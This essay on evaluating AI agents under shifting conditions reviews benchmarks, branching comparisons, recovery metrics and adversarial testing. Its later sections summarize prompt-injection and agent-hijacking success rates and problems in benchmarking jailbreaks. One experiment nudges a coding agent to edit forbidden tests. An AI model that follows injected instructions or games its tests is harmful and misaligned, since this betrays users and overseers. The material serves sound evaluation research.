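The intervals also make the results hard to interpret. GPT-5 mini's successful games on the smallest grid took 23 steps on average, so many probably ended before the first weather change. In longer games, every jump coincides with a weather change, and the change at step 100 coincides with both a jump and a weather change. Wibowo and colleagues recommend measuring the effect of a single change by leaving a period before and after it with no other changes. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka also ran separate tests with one disturbance at a time. GPT-5.2 won nearly every game when it jumped every 10 steps, and did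 worse with some longer intervals. More frequent change does not always make a task harder, because a jump can carry a lost agent to a useful place. Part of this pattern may be chance, though, since each setting had only five games.

In *The World Won't Stay Still*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2026) instead built successive versions of a shop's software. Their system, ProEvolve, represents the data and tools as a graph, so that a change to one part also updates the parts that depend on it. Each series starts from the same original and goes through three revisions. The first adds a capability, such as paying in installments. The second adds shortcuts, such as a tool that retrieves a customer's purchases in one call instead of several. The third removes a capability. The researchers generated 50 series for an online shop, with a total of 200 versions and 3,000 tasks, and five series for airline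 booking.

Each change falls between episodes, so in the terms used here these are static shifts. The scores below are the average share of a task's stages that each agent completed in the online shop:

| Model | Original | Capability added | Shortcuts added | Capability removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 56% | 65% | 77% | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 49% | 46% | 62% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 53% | 52% | 49% | 46% |
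| Qwen3-235B | 59% | 63% | 46% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43% | 57% | 54% | 45% |

Qwen3-235B had the best score on the original version and the worst on the last. GPT-5 made 20.6 tool calls per task on the last version, up from 8.1 on the original, partly because it kept retrying tools that no longer worked. Li and colleagues treat the differences from the original as effects of particular revisions, but the last version contains all three revisions, and each version has its own tasks. It is therefore uncertain whether the removal alone caused the drop from the original version to the last.

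Successive versions of an environment are well suited to testing agents with memory. When the researchers gave agents a record or summary of their work on earlier versions, most made fewer tool calls but completed no more of the task, and some completed less. An agent can do worse with advice about a tool that has since been removed than with no advice at all.

The third design introduces abrupt changes within an episode. *STT-Arena* (Hui, Xu and colleagues, 2026) contains 227 tasks in which a trigger upsets the agent's plan. Each trigger fires when the state of the environment meets a condition, and it changes that state or the available tools. In one example, the agent has to send insulin to a clinic. If it looks up the clinic's opening hours after the vehicle has left, it finds that the clinic will close early and that the delivery deadline has moved from 5 p.m. to 10 a.m.

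Triggers like this need a trial run because an agent may never set them off. In the insulin example, the plan has the agent look up the hours before the vehicle leaves, and an agent that looked them up only once would never set off the change. Hui and colleagues had one model write a plan that ignored the coming change and another carry it out, to confirm that the trigger fired and the plan failed. Three people then reviewed the tasks.

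Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, completing 35.4% of the tasks. Newer models may do better, and the six best models scored between 31% and 35%, too close to rank reliably with 227 tasks. The comparison with a static version is more informative. When the researchers removed the triggers and adjusted the scoring to match, all four models they compared scored higher, and their ranking changed. Failed agents often repeated a tool call that the change had made useless, or made one correction and stopped without checking whether it had worked.

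### Whether the agent is told, and whether it can still succeed

These tests give agents different amounts of help. The robots in *LIBERO-Pro2.0* receive no notice of a change and have to detect it from their usual inputs. Agents in the grid game learn from their instructions that the environment can shift, and a log records when it does. In the insulin example, the new hours appear in a tool's reply, and the simulated customer explains the reason only if the agent asks.

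An unannounced change tests whether the agent notices it and then responds correctly, while an announced change tests only the response. Running both versions can reveal a simple fix. If the refund agent fails in 40% of conversations when the policy changes silently, but in 5% when a system message reports the change, the shop should send the message. Some changes are impossible for the agent to notice. If the policy tool keeps returning a saved copy of the old text for an hour, the resulting errors count toward the shop's failure rate, but a better agent wouldn't prevent them.

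The evaluator also has to know whether the task is still possible after a change. In one *LIBERO-Pro2.0* change, an object blocks the place where the robot should put its load. On the two tasks that involve a basket, one model, LingBot-VA, succeeded every time, so the tasks were still possible. The other 16 models failed every time, which might otherwise have looked like the result of a broken test.

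Some of the benchmark's combined changes are more doubtful. Five models succeeded 70% to 88% of the time when the researchers altered the fit between an object and its container, and 87% to 99% when they changed an object's color. With both changes at once, all five fell to between 9% and 13%. The researchers conclude that robustness to single changes does not carry over to combinations. But these scores are all close to one in eight, the score a model would get by always solving one of the eight tasks and never the others. The other seven tasks may have become impossible with both changes, and the researchers describe reviewing only the 1,648 cases with single changes.

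An evaluator can also include impossible tasks deliberately. In 30 of the *STT-Arena* tasks, no plan works after the change, and the agent passes if it recognizes this and tells the user. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 52% of these tasks and 42% of the easiest solvable ones. The evaluator should report results for impossible and solvable tasks separately, because an agent that declared every task impossible would score 13.2% overall, slightly more than GPT-5.4 mini's 12.9%.

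### How often things should change

None of these four benchmarks presents its schedule as an estimate of how often conditions change in a real deployment. The grid game's intervals have no stated basis in real deployments, the *LIBERO-Pro2.0* averages do not account for how often each change occurs, and every *STT-Arena* task contains a disruption. These designs can compare agents under change, but forecasting performance in deployment also requires knowing how often each change occurs there.

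The evaluator can often estimate how frequently a change interrupts a conversation from dated records, such as policy revisions, software releases and tool outages. Suppose the shop revises its policy once a month and has 2,000 ten-minute conversations a day, spread evenly. About 14 conversations are under way at any moment, so the revision interrupts 14 of the month's 60,000 conversations, or 1 in 4,300. A test schedule with a 2% chance of a revision at each step would put one in 45% of 30-step conversations, about 2,000 times the estimated rate.

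The best use of a progress trigger is therefore to measure the failure rate given that a change occurs. The evaluator then multiplies that rate by the frequency of the change in the records. If the agent fails in 60% of the interrupted conversations, the monthly revision causes about eight failures, compared with 168 a month at the agent's usual rate of 0.28%. The static version of the same change may matter more, because if the new policy raises the failure rate by half a percentage point, it causes ten extra failures every day. The runtime version matters more for a refund tool that stops working in the middle of 1% of conversations, since this affects 600 conversations a month.

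This calculation assumes that the timing of a change is unrelated to the conversation. That is reasonable for a tool outage, but a customer who knows the policy changes at midnight can choose to write at 11:55.

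## Measuring how an agent responds to a change

Running the same episode with and without a change separates the effect of the change from other causes of decline, such as a long conversation.

### Two branches from one starting point

In a controlled comparison, the evaluator runs an episode up to the moment of the change, saves its exact state, and continues from there twice, once with the change and once without it (the control branch). For the refund agent, the saved state includes the order database, the tools, the simulated customers, the conversation so far and the agent's notes.

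Suppose the agent works through 40 difficult requests in one episode, and the shop shortens its return window after request 20. Over many such episodes, the agent handles these shares of requests correctly (all the shop's numbers are still invented):

| Branch | Request 20 | Request 21 | Request 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the change | 90% | 50% | 80% |
| Without the change | 90% | 90% | 86% |
| Difference | 0 points | 40 points | 6 points |

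The lasting effect of the change is a loss of 6 points. The changed branch ends 10 points below where it began, but the agent loses 4 of those points even when nothing changes, perhaps because its notes have become long and confusing.

Fujimoto, Suetterlein and colleagues (2024) made this comparison with trained game-playing agents in *Assessing the Impact of Distribution Shift on Reinforcement Learning Performance*. They ran each agent twice with the same random seeds and distorted the game's images from halfway through one of the runs, so the two were identical until then. They also added up the gap between the runs over time. In the shop, if the agent averages 70% over the 20 requests after the change and would have averaged 88% without it, the change lowers its average by 18 points, which means 3.6 extra mistakes per episode. This total can't be worked out from the 6-point gap at the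 end.

The same approach works with other kinds of agent. *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026) describes a physics simulator that can save and restore its state exactly, so two branches can differ in only one disturbance. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) applies the approach to a language agent that searches for documents. The method removes one of ten search results at one step, replays the run from there with the logged history unchanged, and attributes any later difference to the missing document.

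A difference between a single pair of runs can safely be attributed to the change only if the agent would have behaved identically without it, and language models often don't repeat themselves exactly. Fujimoto and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't cover environments with randomness either. Evaluators can address this by comparing many pairs. With 100 saved openings and one continuation per branch, the standard error of the shop's 6-point difference is about 5.3 points if the two continuations are otherwise unrelated. With 1,000 openings, it is 1.7 points. Evaluators should analyze multiple continuations from the same opening as a cluster.

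Both branches should also contain the same later requests, each scored under the policy in force at the time. A third branch that uses the new policy from request 1 can show whether the agent has trouble with the new policy itself or with the switch. If that branch ends at 83%, half of the 6-point loss would have occurred even if the agent had never seen the old policy.

Comparing agents' responses to successive changes is harder. *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (2026), which tests whether agents can use past experience as conditions change, reports average scores of 68.6, 70.5 and 72.5 associated with three successive changes. The tasks and the changes were different each time, and the paper warns against reading the rise as faster recovery.

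### Describing the fall and the recovery

Four measurements describe most of what happens after a change:

| Measurement | Definition | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate loss | The fall from just before the change to just after it | 40 points |
| Recovery time | The time from the change until performance is back at a target level | 12 requests, if the target is 75% and the agent reaches it at request 32 |
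| Recovery gain | The rise from the lowest point to the end of the test | 30 points |
| Endpoint performance | The level at the end of the test | 80%, against 86% in the control branch |

A large recovery gain doesn't necessarily mean the agent ends up performing well, since an agent that falls to 20% and climbs back to 50% gains 30 points. If the agent never reaches the target, the evaluator should report that it did not recover within 20 requests rather than record 20 as its recovery time.

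Wibowo and colleagues combine most of these measurements into a shift adaptation score (SAS) between 0 and 1:

SAS = √(F × E) / [1 + (T/H) × (1 − G) × (1 − E)]

E is endpoint performance, G is the recovery gain, T is the recovery time, and H is the length of the period after the change. F is the average performance after the change, A, adjusted toward the average before it, B:

F = A − [(1 − A)/(2 − A)] × (A − B)

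The numerator raises the score for good performance, and the denominator lowers it for slow recovery, especially when the agent's final performance is also low. The score excludes immediate loss, which Wibowo and colleagues report separately.

For the shop, A is 0.70 and B is 0.90, so F is 0.746. With E at 0.80, G at 0.30 and T/H at 12/20, the score is 0.71. The control branch scores 0.87, so even an agent that faced no change would score well below 1. Wibowo and colleagues therefore recommend testing a version with no change and reporting the score's components alongside the score.

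The components are needed because very different responses can produce nearly the same score. In the grid game, the learning method A2C scored 0.736 when the program began to round the numbers behind its choices, and PPO scored 0.733 when its view shifted by one cell. A2C fell only to 76% and ended at 78%, while PPO fell to 54% and then climbed to 90%. Someone who needs an agent that never fails badly would choose differently from someone who cares about final performance.

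Oddly, the formula can also give a higher score to an agent whose performance falls further. If the shop's agent had fallen to 30% instead of 50%, with the same average, endpoint and recovery time, its score would have been 0.73 instead of 0.71, because a deeper fall leaves more to regain.

The result also depends on the evaluator's settings. If the target is 85%, which the shop's agent never reaches after the change, the score drops to 0.68. Wibowo and colleagues set the target at 90% for all three learning methods, although PPO had averaged only 73% before the change. PPO's "recovery time" therefore measured how long it took to rise well above its earlier average.

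Smoothing can similarly distort the measured immediate loss. The success rates in the grid game are moving averages over 50 episodes, so one new episode can shift them by at most 2 points. When the view shifted, DQN's success rate fell from about 96% to a low of 17%, but its recorded immediate loss was 1.6 points. Averaging many parallel runs at the same step, as in the shop example, avoids this problem.

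### A hidden rule that changes without notice

These measurements show how well an agent copes with a change, but not whether it has understood what changed. *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, October 2026) is a benchmark that tests both. In one scenario, the agent plans production in a factory. For each work order, it sees eight numbers, such as the remaining hours of labor and the trend in the line's output, and chooses one of four actions, from leaving the schedule alone to moving the order to another line.

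A hidden rule determines which action is best. Only three of the eight numbers matter, and the rule combines them in one of four ways: it adds them up, requires several conditions to all hold, requires any one of them to hold, or checks them in order of priority. The agent knows these four possibilities but not which one applies. Before each batch of eight cases, it can test the rule by inventing up to 16 cases of its own and seeing how well each action would score.

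An episode has 12 batches. After the fifth, sixth or seventh, the rule changes without announcement. A different number replaces one of the three relevant ones, and the effect of one of the other two reverses. The agent can detect the change only from lower payoffs or changed probe results. By default, the benchmark hides completed cases from the agent but keeps their payoffs and the agent's own probes visible.

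The researchers built several continuations from each shared set of opening cases. They drew the later cases in the control branch at random from the ordinary population. In three targeted branches, they chose cases so that the rule change alters the best action in 25%, 50% or 75% of them. This lets an evaluator vary how much the change matters while keeping the opening the same. But the branches share only the opening cases and don't continue from a saved run, so an agent that starts each branch afresh may probe differently even before the change.

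The test set has 256 episodes, spread evenly over the four kinds of rule and four fields of work: finance, healthcare, cybersecurity and manufacturing. The researchers tested eight models. Their main score, calibrated accuracy, gives partial credit for near-best actions and is set so that random choices average 0% and perfect ones score 100%. The last column measures how well each model identified what had changed:

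| Model | Standard test | Rule never changes | Past cases stay visible | Identified the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 67.3% | not tested | not tested | 63.7% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 61.9% | 62.5% | 66.6% | 47.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 52.9% | 67.6% | 70.3% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.7% | 50.6% | 33.8% | 25.9% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 35.1% | 41.1% | 51.5% | 10.0% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 20.6% | 22.8% | 36.5% | 10.3% |
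| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.3% | 12.4% | 28.2% | 13.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.1% | 8.7% | 13.8% | 6.3% |

Across six models, removing the rule change raised accuracy by an average of 6.2 points, and leaving past cases and their results visible as extra evidence raised it by 9.4 points. Including Qwen3.5-9B, the seventh model tested in these conditions, changes these averages to 5.3 and 10.3 points. The weakest models gained almost nothing from removing the rule change because they had hardly learned the original rule.

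Extra evidence can also mislead an agent. Qwen3.8-27B did worse when past cases stayed visible. It ran fewer than half as many probes and almost never repeated an old one after the change, so it may have relied on cases that the new rule had made obsolete. Requiring agents to probe more raised the average number of distinct probes across seven models from 43 to 63 but did not improve accuracy. Wang and colleagues suspect that the models choose uninformative probes, but did not measure this directly.

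Six models performed well enough before the change for a drop to be measurable. Their accuracy fell by an average of 26.9 points in the first batch after the change, and over the last two batches it was still 6.9 to 19.2 points below its earlier level. But these figures compare each model with its own earlier accuracy, not with a control branch in which the rule never changed. The distinction matters for GPT-6 Sol, one of the six, because its accuracy over the whole episode was only 0.6 points higher in the control branch.

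Wang and colleagues attribute the small gap to GPT-6 Sol already being close to its ceiling, but that is hard to reconcile with a lasting fall. The gap could also be small because GPT-6 Sol declined in the unchanged episodes too, where it ran 57 probes instead of 99. Part of its fall would then be unrelated to the change, like 4 of the shop's 10 points. Comparing the two conditions batch by batch would settle the question.

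To find out what the models had understood, the researchers asked them just before the change, and again at the end, which numbers mattered and in which direction. They then compared the two answers with the three real differences: one number removed, one added and one reversed. The score in the table falls when a model misses a real difference or reports a false one.

Models identified 33.5% of the removals and additions but only 10.8% of the reversals. They identified all three changes in 6.8% of episodes and gave the same answer before and after the change in 36.3%. In one factory episode, a rising output trend switched from favoring weaker action to stronger action. GPT-6 Sol identified the newly relevant number but still reported the old direction for the output trend, even though it had run two probes that differed only in that trend. Reversals are harder to get right because a model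 has to know the direction both before and after the change, so some of these misses reflect poor learning of the first rule.

### Temporary faults and lasting changes

In a real deployment, the agent also has to decide whether anything has changed. It should try again if the refund tool times out once, but trying again is a waste of time if the shop has replaced the tool.

Suppose the tool times out at random on 1% of calls, and in one conversation in 1,000 it is permanently unavailable. The probability that it is permanently unavailable is about 9% after one timeout and 91% after two in a row. One retry is very informative, at least if timeouts are independent. Real outages often last for minutes, in which case the agent should wait before it retries.

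Toh, Majumder and colleagues (2026), in *ScrambleToolBench*, tested both situations in August 2026. Their agents do system-administration tasks with 28 tools whose names are meaningless codes, so they have to learn by trial and error what each tool does. An episode consists of five tasks. In one condition, 15% of valid calls return a timeout message. In another, seven of the 28 tools swap names between tasks, so a familiar code suddenly runs a different tool. A third condition sets a limit of ten actions for parts of a task. These are the average results for 15 models:

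| Condition | Episodes with all five tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary tool names | 93% |
| Coded names | 32% |
| Coded names and temporary faults | 26% |
| Coded names and lasting changes | 23% |
| Coded names and time limits | 19% |
| Coded names and all three | 3% |

The coded names alone, before anything has changed, account for 61 of the 90 points in the fall from 93% to 3% that Toh and colleagues emphasize. The other conditions should therefore be compared with the 32% average for coded names alone. From that baseline, temporary faults lower the average by 6 points and lasting changes lower it by 9. The averages also include several models that completed almost no episodes with coded names, so their scores could hardly fall further.

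Some agents treated a temporary fault as lasting. GPT-OSS 20B never retried a call immediately after a timeout, while Claude Sonnet 5 retried immediately 72% of the time. Others treated a lasting change as temporary. Qwen 3.6 27B kept trying one file name after another with a code that had previously searched for files but now returned empty lists.

The two problems are harder to tell apart when they occur together. GPT-5.4 eventually retried 59% of timed-out calls when faults were the only difficulty, but 44% when all three difficulties were present. Claude Sonnet 5 instead retried more in the combined test, and its calls to outdated codes rose from 2.3 to 5.3 per task. The combined test also included time limits, which may account for some of these changes. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) found a related weakness in agents that work through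 a command line. They took successful runs, broke one assumption that each relied on, and checked that the task was still possible. The agents often came across evidence of the change but failed to work out its cause.

Success rates can miss the extra work an agent does to adapt. Claude Sonnet 5 completed every episode with and without lasting changes, but needed 194 actions per episode with them and 116 without. Toh and colleagues compared this extra work with what an efficient strategy would need. Each tool's output has a recognizable format, so an agent that calls a code and gets the wrong tool can look up that tool's old code in its notes and try that next. Repeating this step finds the missing tool with at most six extra calls. The average is lower, at 4.25 per task, because some tasks need no tool that has moved.

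They calculated that Gemini 3.1 Pro used 5.6 times as many extra actions as this strategy and Claude Sonnet 5 used 7.5 times as many. They counted every action beyond the five needed to solve a task as extra, but both models also used more than five when nothing changed. Subtracting the number of actions each model used in unchanged episodes, instead of five, lowers the ratios to about 4.4 for Gemini and 4.8 for Claude. Even this comparison is somewhat harsh, because the strategy assumes the agent has already tried all 28 tools, and both models had typically tried only 21 or 22 by the end of the first task.

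### Randomizing the moment of change

Branching requires an environment that the evaluator can save and restore. This isn't possible for some environments, such as a test that runs through an outside company's service. In those cases, the evaluator can compare different episodes instead, but the comparison is biased if harder episodes are more likely to contain the change, as they are when changes depend on the number of steps.

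*Knowing When to Intervene* (Sawarni, Xing and colleagues, November 2026) solves this by randomizing within the episode. The researchers define in advance the points where an intervention could happen. Each time the agent reaches one, their software records the history so far and decides at random whether to intervene. Among agents with the same history, only chance determines which ones get the intervention, so a difference in their final results is an effect of the intervention. The method doesn't require saved states or access to the model's internals.

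If an intervention comes at a random time in each episode, evaluators can use one set of episodes to learn when it matters most, whereas a fixed time reveals the effect only at that time. In one experiment, a coding agent had up to six attempts at a problem. After each of the first five failures, it received either a neutral note or a message encouraging it to edit the tests, which the rules forbade. The neutral note is a good control because it also interrupts the agent. The message raised the final rate of violations by 3.3 percentage points when it came after the first failure (95% interval 0.6 to 6.1) and by 9.4 points when it came after the fifth (2.9 to 15.9).

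These intervals overlap, and the two figures differ in more than timing. Only agents that have failed five times reach the fifth point, so those agents tend to face harder problems. The coin flips also continue after the first failure, so an agent that got a neutral note then might still get the harmful message later. This shrinks the measured effect of the first message but not of the fifth, which is the last.

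For this reason, Sawarni and colleagues distinguish three quantities: the effect of one intervention when later ones remain random, its effect when no others follow, and the effect of always intervening in a certain kind of situation. The coin flips alone are enough to estimate the first without bias. In practice, they estimate the other two with a statistical model of how the effect depends on the agent's history, and these estimates can be wrong if the model is wrong.

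They checked the third kind of estimate on the customer-service tasks of *τ-bench*, where the intervention was a second model's review of a proposed tool call. They used 2,280 randomized episodes to predict the benefit of nine reviewing rules, such as reviewing every request for order details. They then tested each rule directly in 456 new episodes. For eight of the nine, the direct result fell within the prediction's 95% interval.

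The same design works for changes to the environment, usually with a lower chance of a change at each point, because flipping a fair coin at each of five points would put more than one change in most episodes. An agent that keeps notes across episodes needs to be reset after each one, because the method assumes that a change in one episode doesn't affect the others.

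## Adding an adversary to the test

An adversary is a person or program in the environment that tries to make the agent fail, and it can choose what to do next based on how the agent responds. An outage, by contrast, interrupts a conversation whether or not it makes the agent fail.

### Specifying the adversary

Before the test, the evaluator has to fix what the adversary can do. For the refund agent, the specification might look like this:

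| Decision | Example in the shop |
|---|---|
| What it can alter | Its own messages and attachments, but not the order database or the policy |
| What it knows | The public returns policy and its own past chats, but not the agent's instructions |
| How many attempts it has | 20 conversations, after which the shop closes the account |
| When it may act | At any message, or only after a trigger such as the agent's first refusal |
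| Whether it adapts | It may revise its story after each refusal |

These choices can matter more than the choice of model. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's figures for prompt injection attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, in which an attacker places instructions in material that the agent reads. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. In a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%.

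The evaluator also has to define what counts as a successful attack. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), repeating unchanged harmful requests appeared to succeed 100% of the time when any answer without a refusal phrase counted as a success, but 50% of the time when a language model judged the answers. Changing the number and arrangement of attempts also reversed the ranking of two attacks.

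### Random, scripted and adaptive opponents

A random disturbance ignores the agent's behavior. A scripted attack follows a fixed plan, and an adaptive attack changes in response to the agent. They support different claims:

| Opponent | What a good result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Random disturbance | The agent copes with faults that follow this distribution | Whether someone could pick the most harmful fault |
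| Scripted attack | The agent resists these known attacks | Whether a new attack would work |
| Adaptive attack | An opponent with this access and budget got no further | Whether a better opponent would, and how often real ones try |

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), shows how much a scripted test can miss. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time against an agent built on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Testers then developed attacks for that model on one set of tasks and tried them on held-out tasks, where the best one succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in three other simulated workplaces, so the testers didn't need detailed knowledge of each one.

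Scripted attacks are still useful for checking that a new version hasn't lost an old defense, but the results depend on which model the attacks were developed against. In CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, attacks that had beaten robust models often worked on weaker ones, but the reverse was not true. Attacks collected against a weak model will therefore tend to make a strong model look safer than it is.

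To compare random and adaptive opponents fairly, the evaluator should give them the same powers. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) makes this possible with a benchmark of more than 60 tasks, mostly with simulated robots. Its "disruptor" can alter what the agent observes, the action it carries out, or the environment. The user chooses how often the disruptor acts and whether it adds random noise, attacks deliberately, changes the robot's body or dynamics, or interferes from outside, for example with a second robot arm.

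In one experiment, a language model attacked a four-legged robot by falsifying its observations. The attacker received a description of the task, the robot's current state and its reward, and had to keep the noise level between 0.2 and 0.8. It lowered the robot's performance more than random noise drawn evenly from the same range. Attacking every 100 steps lowered performance more than attacking every 500.

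The shared range doesn't make the comparison entirely fair, though, because evenly drawn noise averages 0.5, while an attacker could choose 0.8 every time. A third condition with constant noise of 0.8 would show whether the language model's choices added anything beyond larger errors. Any worst case found this way also applies only to attackers who stay within the permitted range.

### Adaptive stress testing

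An adversary with wide powers can always cause a crash by doing something absurd. Adaptive stress testing prevents this by penalizing unlikely behavior. Lee (2018) applied the method to an aircraft collision-avoidance system in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, reasoning that some failures are unavoidable in a complex environment and engineers need to know which are most likely.

Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, used the method on a simulated car approaching a crosswalk. The adversary controls the pedestrians' acceleration and the errors in the car's sensors, and learns by trial and error from this score:

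- At each step before a collision, it loses log(1 + M), where M measures how far its action is from what a model of pedestrians and sensors expects.
- If the episode ends without a collision, it loses a further 10,000 points, plus 1,000 for each meter between the car and the nearest pedestrian.

The large penalty makes the adversary find a collision first, and the small ones then favor the collision that needs the least unusual behavior. A score closer to zero means a more ordinary path to the crash:

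| Starting position | Best score | Who was to blame |
|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian, 2 meters from the middle of the near lane | −62 | Pedestrian |
| One pedestrian, 4 meters from the middle of the near lane | −1.7 | Car |
| Two pedestrians, on opposite sides | −52 | Pedestrian |

The second case is the most useful. The pedestrian barely deviated from a steady walk, and the car hit them because its software ignored people until they stepped into the road. Engineers can fix that by making the software account for people beyond the curb. In the other cases, a pedestrian turned toward the car, so those collisions give engineers little information about how to improve it.

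These scores rank failures but don't give their probabilities, and the ranking depends on the pedestrian model. In this model, people on average hold their course whatever the car does. If real pedestrians usually stop for an approaching car, the second collision is less ordinary than its score suggests.

Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, addressed the problem of blame by changing the adversary's goal. A collision counted only if the car had broken formal driving rules for more than a chosen share of the episode. The car was blameless in most of the collisions found with the original goal, but in most of those found with the new goal it behaved improperly for over a quarter of the time steps. The researchers also rewarded the adversary for collisions that differed from earlier ones, because the search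 kept finding the same kind, in which a pedestrian walked up to a car that had already stopped.

The shop could likewise penalize simulated customers for implausible stories and count only failures in which the agent had enough information to decide correctly. A forgery that no employee could detect would still cost the shop money, so it belongs in the failure rate, but finding it repeatedly wouldn't help improve the agent.

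Two variations help after the first search. Lee's differential version looks for failures that occur in one system but not another, which is useful for comparing an old release with a new one. *Bug2Scenario* (2026) starts from a known driving failure and generates variants with the same cause, so that engineers can see where the failure begins and ends.

### Repeated attempts and hostile users

If an attack works with probability q on each attempt and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ. An attack that works 2% of the time therefore succeeds at least once in 50 attempts with probability

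1 − 0.98⁵⁰ = 0.64, or 64%

Independence is a strong assumption. If the attack works 20% of the time on one request in ten and never on the others, the average is still 2%, but 50 attempts at a randomly chosen request succeed only about 10% of the time. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) allows for this by modeling the success probability as variable. An attacker who learns from each refusal can instead raise the chance of success above the estimate that assumes independence.

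Repeated attacks tend to succeed less often than they would if each attempt were independent. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes success rates against Claude Opus 5 of 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% within 15, where independence would predict 3.0%. For the earlier Opus 4.8, the rates were 0.5% and 5.5%, against a prediction of 7.2%. The gap was much wider in CAISI's tests, where 25 attempts raised the average success rate on five malicious tasks from 57% to 80%, although 25 independent attempts with a 57% chance each would almost certainly succeed at least once. The evaluator should therefore measure success at the number of attempts a real attacker would have.

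To turn an attack's success rate into a failure rate for the whole deployment, the evaluator also needs the share of users who are hostile. Suppose 0.5% of the shop's users are hostile and make the agent fail 20% of the time, while it fails 0.1% of the time with everyone else. (These numbers are invented, like the shop's others.) If all users start equally many conversations, the overall rate is

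0.005 × 0.20 + 0.995 × 0.001 = 0.001995, or about 0.20%

The two terms are almost equal, so about half the failures come from the 1 user in 200 who is hostile. But hostile users may start more or fewer conversations than others. If each starts ten times as many, they account for 4.8% of conversations and 91% of failures, and the overall rate rises to 1.05%. Counting hostile accounts would not reveal this, so the evaluator should count conversations.

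### Estimating a violation rate with SCARCE

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SCARCE*, estimate how often a language model breaks its safety rules when a stated share η of its users is hostile. They assume that ordinary users cause almost no violations, so that

violation rate ≈ η × success rate of the attack

The test used an automated attacker that tried each request up to 20 times, and a second model, Llama-Guard-3-8B, judged the answers. The attack succeeded 5% to 25% of the time, depending on the attempt. If one user in 1,000 is hostile, the violation rate is 5 to 25 in 100,000.

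SCARCE estimates such rates by a form of splitting, which works toward failures through near misses. To measure how near an answer comes, it uses the judge model's internal activations to give the answer a score. The researchers estimate how often the score passes a threshold, then correct for the threshold's mistakes:

violation rate = share above the threshold × precision / recall

Precision is the share of answers above the threshold that are real violations, and recall is the share of real violations that are above it. If 8 answers in 100,000 pass the threshold, with a precision of 90% and a recall of 75%, the estimated violation rate is 9.6 in 100,000.

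The estimates differed from reference values by 2.6% on average, but the reference values were uncertain by about 28% in either direction, so this isn't evidence of 2.6% accuracy. The reference values also came from multiplying measured attack success by η, so the comparison tests the calculation but not the assumptions about users. When the researchers switched to another style of attack and kept the old correction, the error rose to about 42%. Recalculating the correction with labeled examples of the new attack reduced the error to 2.9%.

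When an attack succeeds this often, an evaluator could get the same number more simply by running 1,000 attacked conversations, measuring a success rate of around 10% with a relative error of about 9.5%, and multiplying by η. Splitting becomes worthwhile when the attack rarely succeeds. The evaluator should also check the assumption about ordinary users. In the shop, leaving out their failures would halve the estimate, from 0.20% to 0.10%.

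### When the deployment distribution depends on the agent

The hostile share isn't a fixed property of the shop, because an agent that is easier to cheat attracts more people who try. Suppose hostile users make up 0.1% of users at launch, and the shop compares its current agent with a rival that makes fewer ordinary mistakes but is easier to manipulate:

| | Current agent | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate with ordinary users | 0.1% | 0.05% |
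| Failure rate with hostile users | 20% | 30% |
| Overall rate at launch, 0.1% hostile | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Hostile share after word spreads | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Overall rate after word spreads | 0.14% | 0.20% |

If the shop tests at the launch mix, it picks the rival, which then turns out worse. In the earlier notation, the shop needs R(agent, D) for a D that depends on the agent. Trivedi and colleagues argue that broadening a test distribution can't solve this problem if the distribution is the same for every agent.

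They also prove that an agent can get better on past data while getting worse in deployment, assuming that other people's reactions are strong and harm the agent's performance. Some reactions help instead, as when customers learn to include their order number. Estimating the direction and size of the effect therefore requires evidence about the particular deployment.

Trivedi and colleagues want tests with opponents that adapt strategically. For such tests, the evaluator must specify how the opponents update their behavior, how deeply they model the agent's reasoning about them, which stable outcome the test should measure, and how to compare scores between runs. Trivedi and colleagues find no existing method that meets all these requirements, and note that most adversarial testing still happens in a single round or batch.

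The shop could approximate such a test by running several rounds. After each round, simulated fraudsters learn which stories got a refund, and those who earn too little for their effort leave. Both agents should face the same initial fraudsters, the same rule for updating them and the same number of rounds. Comparing the agents' failure rates in each round then shows whether an early advantage lasts, though only under the assumed update rule.

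### Should the worst case decide a release?

Evaluators can often find an attack that works without knowing how often anyone will use it, and they disagree about how such an attack should affect the decision to release a model. One objection to relying on the worst case is that no model might pass. In the competition that CAISI helped analyze, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts against 13 leading models, and every model failed at least once. A rule against releasing any model with a known successful attack would have blocked all 13, even though the number of successful attacks differed sharply between them. Wang, Dong and colleagues also object that showing a model can fail doesn't show how likely it is to fail with a realistic mix of users.

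The argument for testing the worst case is that attackers don't choose scenarios at random. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios. If these were a random sample, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be 2.3%, but an attacker can look for a scenario outside the sample where an attack works and reuse it. The competition also found families of attacks that worked across many models and tasks, so a rare attack can become common once people share it. CAISI argues that a low success rate is no reason to dismiss an attack that steals large amounts of data.

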